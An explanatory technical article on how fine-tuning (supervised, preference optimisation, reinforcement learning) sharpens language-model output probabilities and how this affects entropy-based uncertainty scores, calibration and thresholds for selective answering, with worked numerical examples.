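# Why entropy-based uncertainty estimates degrade when language models are fine-tuned, and how this affects selective answering

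## How entropy scores are used to decide which questions to answer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Answers tend to be wrong more often when the probability is spread over many tokens than when one token has nearly all of it. Entropy is the standard measure of this spread, and a system can use it to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, which is called selective answering. However, most models that people use have been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further after their initial training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning usually concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, and many studies report that entropy then predicts errors less well, though others find no decline or even an improvement.

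*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an arbitrary error. When asked "What is the target of sotorasib?", a cancer drug, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct mutant protein, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which has a different mutation. A selective-answering system lets the model generate its answer, computes a confidence score for it, and shows it to the user only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know", or the question goes to a person. The system works only to the extent that wrong answers such as G12D tend to get lower scores than right ones.

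### Three scores and what they cost

Suppose the answer has three tokens, with made-up probabilities. The model first gives "KRAS" a probability of 0.9 and "EGFR", another protein, 0.1. After "KRAS", it gives "G12" a probability of 1. After "G12", it gives "C" 0.6 and "D" 0.4.

Token entropy at position $l$ is

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\ln p(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens produced so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally probable. The three positions give 0.33, 0 and 0.67, so the mean token entropy of the answer is 0.33.

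Mean log-probability looks only at the $L$ tokens that the model actually produced:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The mean log-probability is (ln 0.9 + ln 1 + ln 0.6)/3, or −0.21, for "KRAS G12C" and −0.34 for "KRAS G12D". Papers often report it with the sign reversed, as the mean negative log-likelihood, or exponentiate that to get perplexity. They also often group it with the entropy methods, although it is a different quantity. The mean token entropy is 0.33 whether the model ends on C or D, because the three distributions are the same either way, while the mean log-probability is lower when the model ends on D, the less probable letter. If the model draws its tokens at random from these distributions, the negative log-probability at each position equals the entropy on average. If it always takes the most probable token, the two generally differ.

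Dividing by $L$ is optional, but without it long answers look uncertain merely for being long, because the log-probability of a sequence falls as the sequence gets longer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the division amounts to assuming, with little theoretical justification, that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. In their experiments, the division made a large difference on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, and none on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions with very short answers.

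The same paper introduced semantic entropy. Its starting point was that token-level scores treat a choice between two wordings as if it were a choice between two answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and sorting them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other in the context of the question, which a separate language model judges. The probability $p(c \mid x)$ of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its cluster, and

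$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and clustering doesn't change it because each answer has a different meaning. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two have the same meaning and a combined probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is only 0.33.

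Farquhar and colleagues later rescaled the cluster probabilities to add up to one, since length normalisation can otherwise push their sum above one. They also introduced a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and counts how many sampled answers fall into each cluster. They needed it for GPT-4, whose interface did not expose probabilities at the time, and it performed about as well. For ten sampled answers to the sotorasib question, of which five are G12C in various phrasings, four are G12D and one is EGFR, the discrete version again gives 0.94, this time for a model that is wrong half the time.

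Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. It detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning a different random seed would have produced a different answer. A model that had learned the wrong answer G12D from faulty training text and gave it in all ten samples would get a semantic entropy of zero.

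The scores differ a good deal in how much computation they need. Token entropy and mean log-probability come from the same pass that generates the answer, so they require almost no extra computation. However, token entropy requires the full distribution at every step, which a commercial interface may not return. Semantic entropy requires additional samples (Farquhar and colleagues use ten) and comparisons between them, up to 45 pairs for ten answers. Kuhn and colleagues say the comparisons take little computation because the model that makes them is small, and that most of the computation goes into sampling. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of methods that lists the computation needed as low for the token scores and high for semantic entropy.

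Sampling also introduces settings that the token scores do not have, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks improbable tokens. Raising it makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. "Semantic entropy" can therefore refer to somewhat different measurements in different papers.

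### Coverage, risk and the choice of threshold

Chow was studying classifiers that can decline to answer by 1957. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the version that assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejections, where the best rule minimises the expected total penalty. These penalties are hard to set, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) illustrates with an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver. That paper brought selective prediction to deep networks in a form that needs no penalties, and work on language models has largely adopted it.

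Their selective classifier is a pair. One function, $f$, gives an answer to every input. A second, $g$, equals 1 if the confidence score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Coverage is the fraction of questions for which $g$ is 1. Risk is the error rate among those questions only:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

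If a model's answers to ten questions are sorted from most to least confident, they might turn out to be right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A threshold that lets through the first six gives 60% coverage and, since one of the six is wrong, 17% risk. Answering everything raises the risk to 40%, while answering only the first three lowers it to zero at 30% coverage. Moving the threshold one question at a time traces out the risk-coverage curve. Risk does not always rise with coverage. In this example it jumps to 25% at 40% coverage, because the fourth answer is wrong, and then falls as the next two correct answers are included.

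An operator has to set the threshold before the correct answers are available, usually using a separate set of labelled questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on that set within the target. The procedure in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* adds a statistical margin, so that the true error rate exceeds the target only with a small probability chosen in advance. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, it guaranteed an error of 2% (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five) with 99.9% probability, while still answering almost 60% of the cases. The guarantee assumes that later questions resemble the labelled ones, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If fine-tuning damages the score,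 either the model must leave more questions unanswered to keep the same error rate, or no threshold can meet the target.

Entropy scores sometimes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones in experiments by Phillips and colleagues, who tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a large share of the questions had a semantic entropy near zero. The model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly, so a threshold on entropy could not reliably separate them. With Ministral 8B on a set of biomedical questions, the entropy scores never brought the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage.

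### Which numbers measure ranking and which measure calibration

Papers usually summarise these curves rather than printing them in full. The summaries do not all measure the same property, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about fine-tuning. The ten questions above are enough to compute the common summaries.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risks at each possible cut-off, which is 0.189 for the ten questions. AURC also falls when the model simply gets more answers right, so *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same answers. A perfect ordering would put the six right answers ahead of the four wrong ones and score 0.113. The difference, called the excess AURC or E-AURC, is 0.076.

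AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. A score that ranks answers no better than chance would get 0.5.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks how much of the possible gain over random rejection a score achieves. In the version that Vashurin and colleagues use, each AUC in the formula is the area under a curve of average answer quality as the system rejects more and more answers:

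$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{score}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}$$

With accuracy as the measure of quality, the ratio for the ten questions is 0.74. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives 0. A negative value means that uncertainty is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, which Malinin and Gales (2020) call "perverse" in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. Values from different papers may not be comparable. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, computes the ratio only up to the point where the system has rejected half the answers.

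Expected calibration error (ECE) is a different kind of number. It sorts answers into $M$ bins by their stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Suppose that the six most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and the other four 0.70. Their accuracies are 0.83 and 0.25, which makes the ECE 0.25, a badly overconfident model. Now scale the confidences down, keeping their order, until the two averages match the accuracies. The ECE drops to zero while AURC, E-AURC, AUROC and PRR stay exactly where they were. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Give every answer a confidence of 0.6, the overall accuracy, and the ECE is again zero, but the AUROC is 0.5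 and the score is worthless for selection.

| Measure | Value for the ten questions | Better when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.189 | lower | ranking and accuracy mixed together |
| E-AURC | 0.076 | lower | ranking, on a scale that depends on accuracy |
| AUROC | 0.83 | higher | ranking |
| PRR | 0.74 | higher | ranking |
| ECE | 0.25 | lower | calibration |

When a system applies a threshold chosen on labelled data, only the order of the scores decides which answers get through. AUROC measures how well the scores are ordered, so it is arguably more useful than calibration for such a system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values are meaningful. That seems right for a user who reads "80% sure" and has to decide what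 to do about it. But Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does little to bring a selective classifier closer to the ideal curve. Worse calibration after fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that selective answering got worse.

Entropy scores are useful but far from perfect on the ranking measures. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for it over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering. Whether semantic entropy is worth the extra computation depends on the length of the answer. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length, sequence probability did best of the simple scores on answers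 of one or two characters, with a PRR of 0.71 against 0.68 for mean token entropy and 0.64 for semantic entropy. On outputs of more than 210 characters, semantic entropy fell to 0.44 and mean token entropy to 0.17.

### Abstaining outside the model or inside it

Selective answering decides whether to give an answer after the model has produced its output, without changing the model, whereas abstention training teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise get the question wrong. One method collects the training questions that the model fails, replaces the target answers with an admission of ignorance, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Another rewards the model more for abstaining than for making an error, but less than for answering correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) applied a similar idea earlier to image classification in *SelectiveNet*, where they built a reject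 option into the network and trained it together with the classifier for a coverage that the user specifies in advance.

A selective-answering system has a threshold that the operator can move, so it traces a whole risk-coverage curve, while a model that has learned to abstain has one answer rate and one error rate, which give a single point on the same plot. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual scores can easily mislead when the two are compared. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if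 it answered only its most confident 5%. The paper therefore proposes comparing error rates at matched coverage, with the threshold set so that the selective system answers the same fraction of questions as the trained model.

### What fine-tuning changes

Nearly everything above applies to any language model, but the evidence comes from models at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it in one or more of the following ways.

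Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with the answers it should give, raising the probability of those answers token by token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one relatively more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without training a separate model to score the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Accuracy training is reinforcement learning that scores only correctness; Zhang and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a way to update weights under any of these objectives. Training adjusts only pairs of small matrices, and the model adds their product to the original weights, which stay fixed.

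Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on pre-trained OPT models, while Farquhar and colleagues tested it on chat and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 is well above chance, so fine-tuning does not eliminate the signal. The small gap between this and Kuhn and colleagues' 0.83 does not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the two papers used different models, questions and grading methods. A fair test would give a base model and its fine-tuned version the same questions and compare how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones in each.

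## What each kind of fine-tuning rewards, and what that does to output probabilities

A base model and its fine-tuned version can give the same answer with very different probabilities, because training scored them by different rules. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and that A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to the other 40%. Pre-training rewards the model for giving A a probability of 0.6, while reinforcement learning for correct answers rewards it for giving A a probability of 1. An entropy threshold can flag these questions when A has a probability of 0.6, but not when it has a probability of 1.

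### Pre-training

Pre-training minimises the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If token $v$ comes next with true frequency $q(v)$ and the model gives it probability $p(v)$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v) = H(q) + KL(q\,\|\,p)$$

The model cannot change $H(q)$, the entropy of the true frequencies. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Statisticians call such a loss a proper scoring rule. For the 60/40 questions, the average loss is 0.67 if the model gives A a probability of 0.6, and 0.98 if it gives A a probability of 0.9. If it gives A a probability of 1, the loss is infinite whenever B is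 right.

This result is about single tokens, but selective answering needs the probability that a whole answer is right, however the model words it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give an argument for why calibration on tokens might lead to calibration on whole answers. They sample answers and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, but use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right. For example, the largest group should be right on 70% of the questions where the confidence is 70%.

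Now suppose the model is right only 60% of the time. On each of these questions, multiplying the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by 0.64 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one would lower the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduce the average loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if its loss can't be lowered by reweighting the favoured answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it.

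The rest of the argument is less secure because it assumes that pre-training already makes every easily learnable improvement, and earlier work on classifiers has proved only a weaker version of this. It also requires that these edits be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which requires an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The paper proves that a small circuit could carry out the edit if it had such estimates at every token, but not that training would produce the circuit.

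The theory therefore predicts calibration only under certain conditions:

- Training uses the log loss, and developers stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why some image classifiers, which people often train past that point, are badly overconfident.
- The questions resemble the training data. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, does not meet this condition.
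- The model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Step-by-step reasoning often violates this, because the final answer depends on working that the model has yet to produce.

The last condition can be checked without knowing any correct answers, by training a small LoRA adapter to output the model's own distribution over answers. Calibration was better in the settings where the adapter did this well, in tests of Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. Nearly all the base models in the study were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

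Calibration over meanings helps selective answering as long as confidence varies between questions, because higher-confidence answers are then right more often. Fine-tuning can remove this relationship between confidence and accuracy.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pre-training, so Nakkiran and colleagues extend their prediction to it. But pre-training text contains many similar contexts with different continuations, while a fine-tuning set usually has one target answer per prompt, and the model is often trained on that set several times. In such a set, the target follows its prompt every time, so log loss, as a proper scoring rule, is lowest on that prompt when the model gives the target a probability of 1.

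The gradient shows how this happens. A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_v$ for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = \text{target}]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. In the sotorasib example, the model gave "C" 0.6 and "D" 0.4 at the last position. If the target is "C", the derivative is −0.4 for "C" and +0.4 for "D", so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the second. Once "C" reaches 0.95, the push has shrunk to 0.05. It would vanish only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce.

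In ordinary prose, a target text may contain "essentially" where "basically" would have done equally well, as Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this variety naturally weakens the gradient by keeping target probabilities at around 0.60 to 0.85. That explanation seems incomplete, since the gradient on a target's logit still has a magnitude of 0.4 when the target's probability is 0.6. The model doesn't drift toward certainty about one word because the next example with a similar context may have the other word as its target. A dataset with one short answer to each factual question has no such competing examples.

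Supervised fine-tuning does not lower entropy at every step, however. Yu and colleagues note that how strongly training pushes on a token depends on the probability of the target, whereas entropy doesn't depend on the target at all. A model can be nearly certain of one token when the label is another. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these cases "confident conflicts" in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, and give the example of a model that predicts "ball" where the label is "truncated icosahedron". To fit such a target, training has to move probability from one token to the other, so entropy rises before it falls.

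These tokens also receive large gradients. If the target has a probability of 0.02 and a single rival has 0.97, the gradient over all the logits has a length of about 1.4. The length would be about 1.0 if the remaining probability were instead spread over 49 rivals with 0.02 each. When Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss the tokens that were in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, the model lost almost none of its general abilities. They measured benchmark accuracy rather than confidence, so it is unclear whether excluding these tokens would also preserve the entropy signal.

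#### Targets the model does not know

A fine-tuning set may also contain facts that the base model never learned. The quickest way to lower the loss on many such examples at once is to learn what kind of answer they tend to have. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use "blind guess" for the single distribution that the model gives for all unfamiliar questions. With log loss, the best blind guess is the overall distribution of the targets. If the unfamiliar questions ask for birthplaces and a fifth of the targets are London, the best blind guess gives London a probability of 0.2. This distribution has high entropy, so an entropy threshold would filter out the guess.

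With further training, the model can lower the loss more by memorising the facts one at a time. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tracked this in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in ten greedy answers and 160 sampled ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data (epochs), when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that stage. After 50 epochs, the model reproduced every training answer, and including the unknown facts lowered its accuracy on new questions.

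| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the early stop | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

On test questions the base model had always got right, training on unknown facts alone lowered accuracy from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats such losses as forgetting and measures them on well-known facts left out of the training set. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues support this with experiments on invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). When they fine-tuned a small model on new people, its performance on the people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns that locate a person's name barely changed,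 and a network with one hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main effects. The new facts therefore probably overwrite stored associations.

None of this shows that the new errors are confident, because Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not entropy. *PRISM* (2026) describes a body of work arguing that imitating fixed targets can push a model to state confidently what it does not reliably know, and mentions softer targets as one remedy. Softer targets would reduce confidence because, if the label gives the target a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model also gives it 0.9.

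### Preference optimisation

For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the response that an annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. A frozen copy of the model from before DPO serves as the reference, $\pi_{ref}$. The loss depends on a single number, the margin:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin starts at zero and grows as training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Since $-\ln\sigma(u) = \ln(1+e^{-u})$, its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. Setting $u = \beta\Delta$ and applying the chain rule gives

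$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is negative at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that, for a preference pair about a fact missing from the reference model, gradient descent drives the margin to infinity. The gap between the two highest logits at the first answer token then also goes to infinity, and the entropy there goes to zero.

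When a pair's label is consistent, the loss always favors a larger margin $\Delta$, but the push weakens quickly as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.05 at a margin of 0, −0.027 at 10, −0.0007 at 50 and −0.000005 at 100. At large margins the derivative shrinks exponentially, so the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a margin of 10, however, the push is still more than half as strong as at the start, even though the odds between the two responses have already changed by a factor of 22,000. If annotators disagree, the loss has a finite minimum. For example, when 80% of them prefer one response, the minimum is at $\beta\Delta = \ln 4$, a margin of about 14.

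The step from the margin to the entropy is weaker. The proof treats the difference between two responses as the gap between the model's two highest logits. That works if the two responses share nearly all the probability, as G12C and G12D do in the sotorasib example. But the theorem is about facts the model does not know, and for those the proof assumes that the reference distribution is nearly uniform. If ten answers each have a probability of 0.1, and training lowers the rejected answer's probability towards zero and spreads its share evenly over the other nine, the margin goes to infinity. But the entropy falls only from 2.30 to 2.20, and the two highest logits stay tied.

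DPO's gradient does favour more concentration than that. Huang and colleagues give its logit gradients for each response. At the token where the responses first differ, these gradients add up to an upward push of $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ on the preferred token's logit, an equal downward push on the rejected token's logit, and no direct push on the other logits. Tokens that the two responses share before that point get no direct push either, because the gradients from the two responses cancel there.

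If the logits of ten initially equally probable one-token answers moved freely under this gradient, a margin of 10 would raise the preferred answer's probability to 0.95. With 1,000 such answers, the same margin would raise it to only 0.13, and the entropy would fall from 6.91 to 6.40. The theorem's conclusion holds in the limit in this idealised case, but a broad distribution takes much longer to collapse. Real logits don't move freely, because all prompts share the same weights. Also, for a given ratio between the two responses' probabilities, the loss is the same whether the preferred response becomes more probable or both become less probable.

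The measurements in the paper look more like slow growth than divergence. Over ten epochs of DPO on Mistral 7B, the average gap between the two highest logits grew from 3.61 after the first epoch to 4.51 after the last. A gap of 3.61 makes the top token 37 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 4.51 makes it 91 times as probable. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth. Huang and colleagues nonetheless propose a version of DPO that caps the margin, which makes sense for long training runs even if the theorem overstates the danger.

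They also call the factor $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ an accelerator compared with supervised fine-tuning, but it is always smaller than $\beta$, so with the usual values of $\beta$ it makes each gradient smaller. A more important difference is probably that DPO's loss is not a proper scoring rule for answers, because it doesn't compare the probability of an answer with how often such answers are right. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, although it doesn't rule it out.

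### Reinforcement learning for correct answers

Accuracy training makes the case for sharpening clearest. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ is correct, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_y p(y)\,q(y)$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability from a less likely answer to a more likely one always raises $J$, so the best policy gives the likeliest answer every time. For the 60/40 questions, a model that samples A and B in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a model that always gives A scores 0.60. With the rewards of +1 and −1 that Zhang and colleagues use, the scores are 0.04 and 0.20, and the ranking is the same.

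The optimum would be the same whether A were right 51% or 99% of the time. The entropy is zero in both cases, so it no longer indicates which questions are doubtful. Log loss prevents this because its penalty for a wrong answer increases with the probability the model gave that answer. A correctness reward penalizes an error equally whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

The gradient of $J$ with respect to an answer's logit is $p(y)\,(q(y) - J)$, so training raises the logits of answers that do better than the current average. When the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, the gradient is +0.048 for A and −0.048 for B. If every sampled answer is wrong, they all earn the same reward and the logits are not pushed up or down. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes hardest towards targets to which the model assigns low probability. Diao and colleagues found few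 of these confident conflicts in text that a model had generated itself, and this kind of reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own text.

Developers often subtract a penalty, $\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$, to keep the model close to its starting point. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{ref}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

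where $r$ is the expected reward of an answer. Suppose the reference model gives A and B their true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, which are also their expected rewards, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of A become 1.5 × $e^2$, or about 11 to 1. Its probability rises to 0.92, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29. The penalty thus limits the sharpening without preventing it. Under the same formula, a question with a 90/10 split would end up at 0.99996, so the two questions would stay in the right order, but both would now look fairly certain.

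DPO comes from the same formula for the optimum, rearranged to give the reward. It defines the reward of a response as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{ref})$, leaving out a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. A finite difference in reward between two responses gives a finite margin. But when the preferences are unanimous, DPO's margin grows without limit, because in its model of how people choose, one response wins every time only if the difference in reward is infinite.

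### From training prompts to unseen questions

These derivations assume that the probabilities for each prompt can change independently, so their results apply to training prompts, or to groups of prompts that the model cannot tell apart. A single training question has a fixed correct answer, which a large enough network can memorise. The 60/40 case matters mostly for new questions, where the result depends on how the network generalises.

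Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and evaluating it on held-out questions of the same kind. They ranked how unfamiliar the questions were by how badly the base model did on them. After supervised fine-tuning with targets spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions for the most unfamiliar questions approached an even spread. When they changed only the targets of the unfamiliar training examples, to half B and half C, the predictions approached that split instead. In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning left the model suitably uncertain about what it didn't know.

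Their reinforcement-learning experiments gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining earned −3 and abstained when it earned 0, as the calculation predicts. The calculation doesn't predict the entropy of the guesses, because if all four letters are equally likely to be right, always choosing B earns the same average as choosing at random.

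In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with biographies, however, a model pre-trained with the log loss alone made confident, wrong predictions about unseen people as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. Predicting the overall distribution of birthplaces, employers and so on would have given the lowest loss for unseen people. Training with a proper scoring rule therefore does not prevent overconfidence on inputs unlike those in training. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so its confidence remained somewhat useful for choosing which questions to answer.

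A likely reason for the difference is that Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning data included questions the model could not answer, and spreading probability over several answers lowered the loss on them. In the biography experiment, the model could eventually learn about every person in the training data, so less and less of the training rewarded spreading probability in this way. If that is right, the 50-epoch runs of Gekhman and colleagues should also make entropy less informative on new questions, because by the end the model had memorised every example it once had to guess. For DPO and accuracy training, the corresponding assumption is that a model which learns to concentrate probability on a few answers to its training prompts will do the same on unseen questions. Neither the theorem nor the reward argument establishes this.

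## When a more confident model ranks its own answers worse

Fine-tuning may sharpen a model's probabilities on new questions as well as on its training prompts without changing how well selective answering works, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. If every score passes through the same strictly increasing function, the order stays the same, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do too. Each old threshold has a new equivalent that accepts the same answers.

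### A common temperature keeps the order

The simplest case is a model that chooses between two candidate answers, where fine-tuning has the same effect as dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the higher logit and the lower one, the favoured answer has the probability

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose two questions have gaps $\Delta_1 > \Delta_2$. Since $s_T$ increases with $\Delta/T$, the first question has the higher score at every positive temperature $T$. Ranking by entropy doesn't change either, because with two candidates, entropy falls steadily as the favourite's probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The favourite also stays the same, so each answer remains right or wrong as before. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the model's confidence on every question without changing the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve.

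However, a threshold left at its old value fails. The odds of the favoured answer are $e^{\Delta/T}$, so halving the temperature squares them. An answer with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. Squaring gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. If the operator withheld answers below 0.90, the system now also shows those that used to score between 0.75 and 0.90, and users see more errors. Raising the threshold to 0.988 restores the old behaviour exactly. An operator who uses entropy would need to lower the threshold from 0.33 to 0.07.

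Finding the new threshold requires labelled answers from the fine-tuned model. Rabanser and Papernot give the typical deviation from the intended coverage $c$ as roughly $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$ for $m$ labelled questions, or about two percentage points for 60% coverage and 500 questions. An outdated threshold therefore takes little labelled data to fix. If the ranking has deteriorated, no threshold will restore the old error rate at the old coverage, so searching for one is a good way to tell the two problems apart.

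The proof does not extend to three or more candidates. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one question has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 3, the second question has the higher top probability (0.428 against 0.411), but at a temperature of 1, the first does (0.576 against 0.512). The order reverses because lowering the temperature shifts probability away from candidates well below the top one but barely separates two that are nearly tied.

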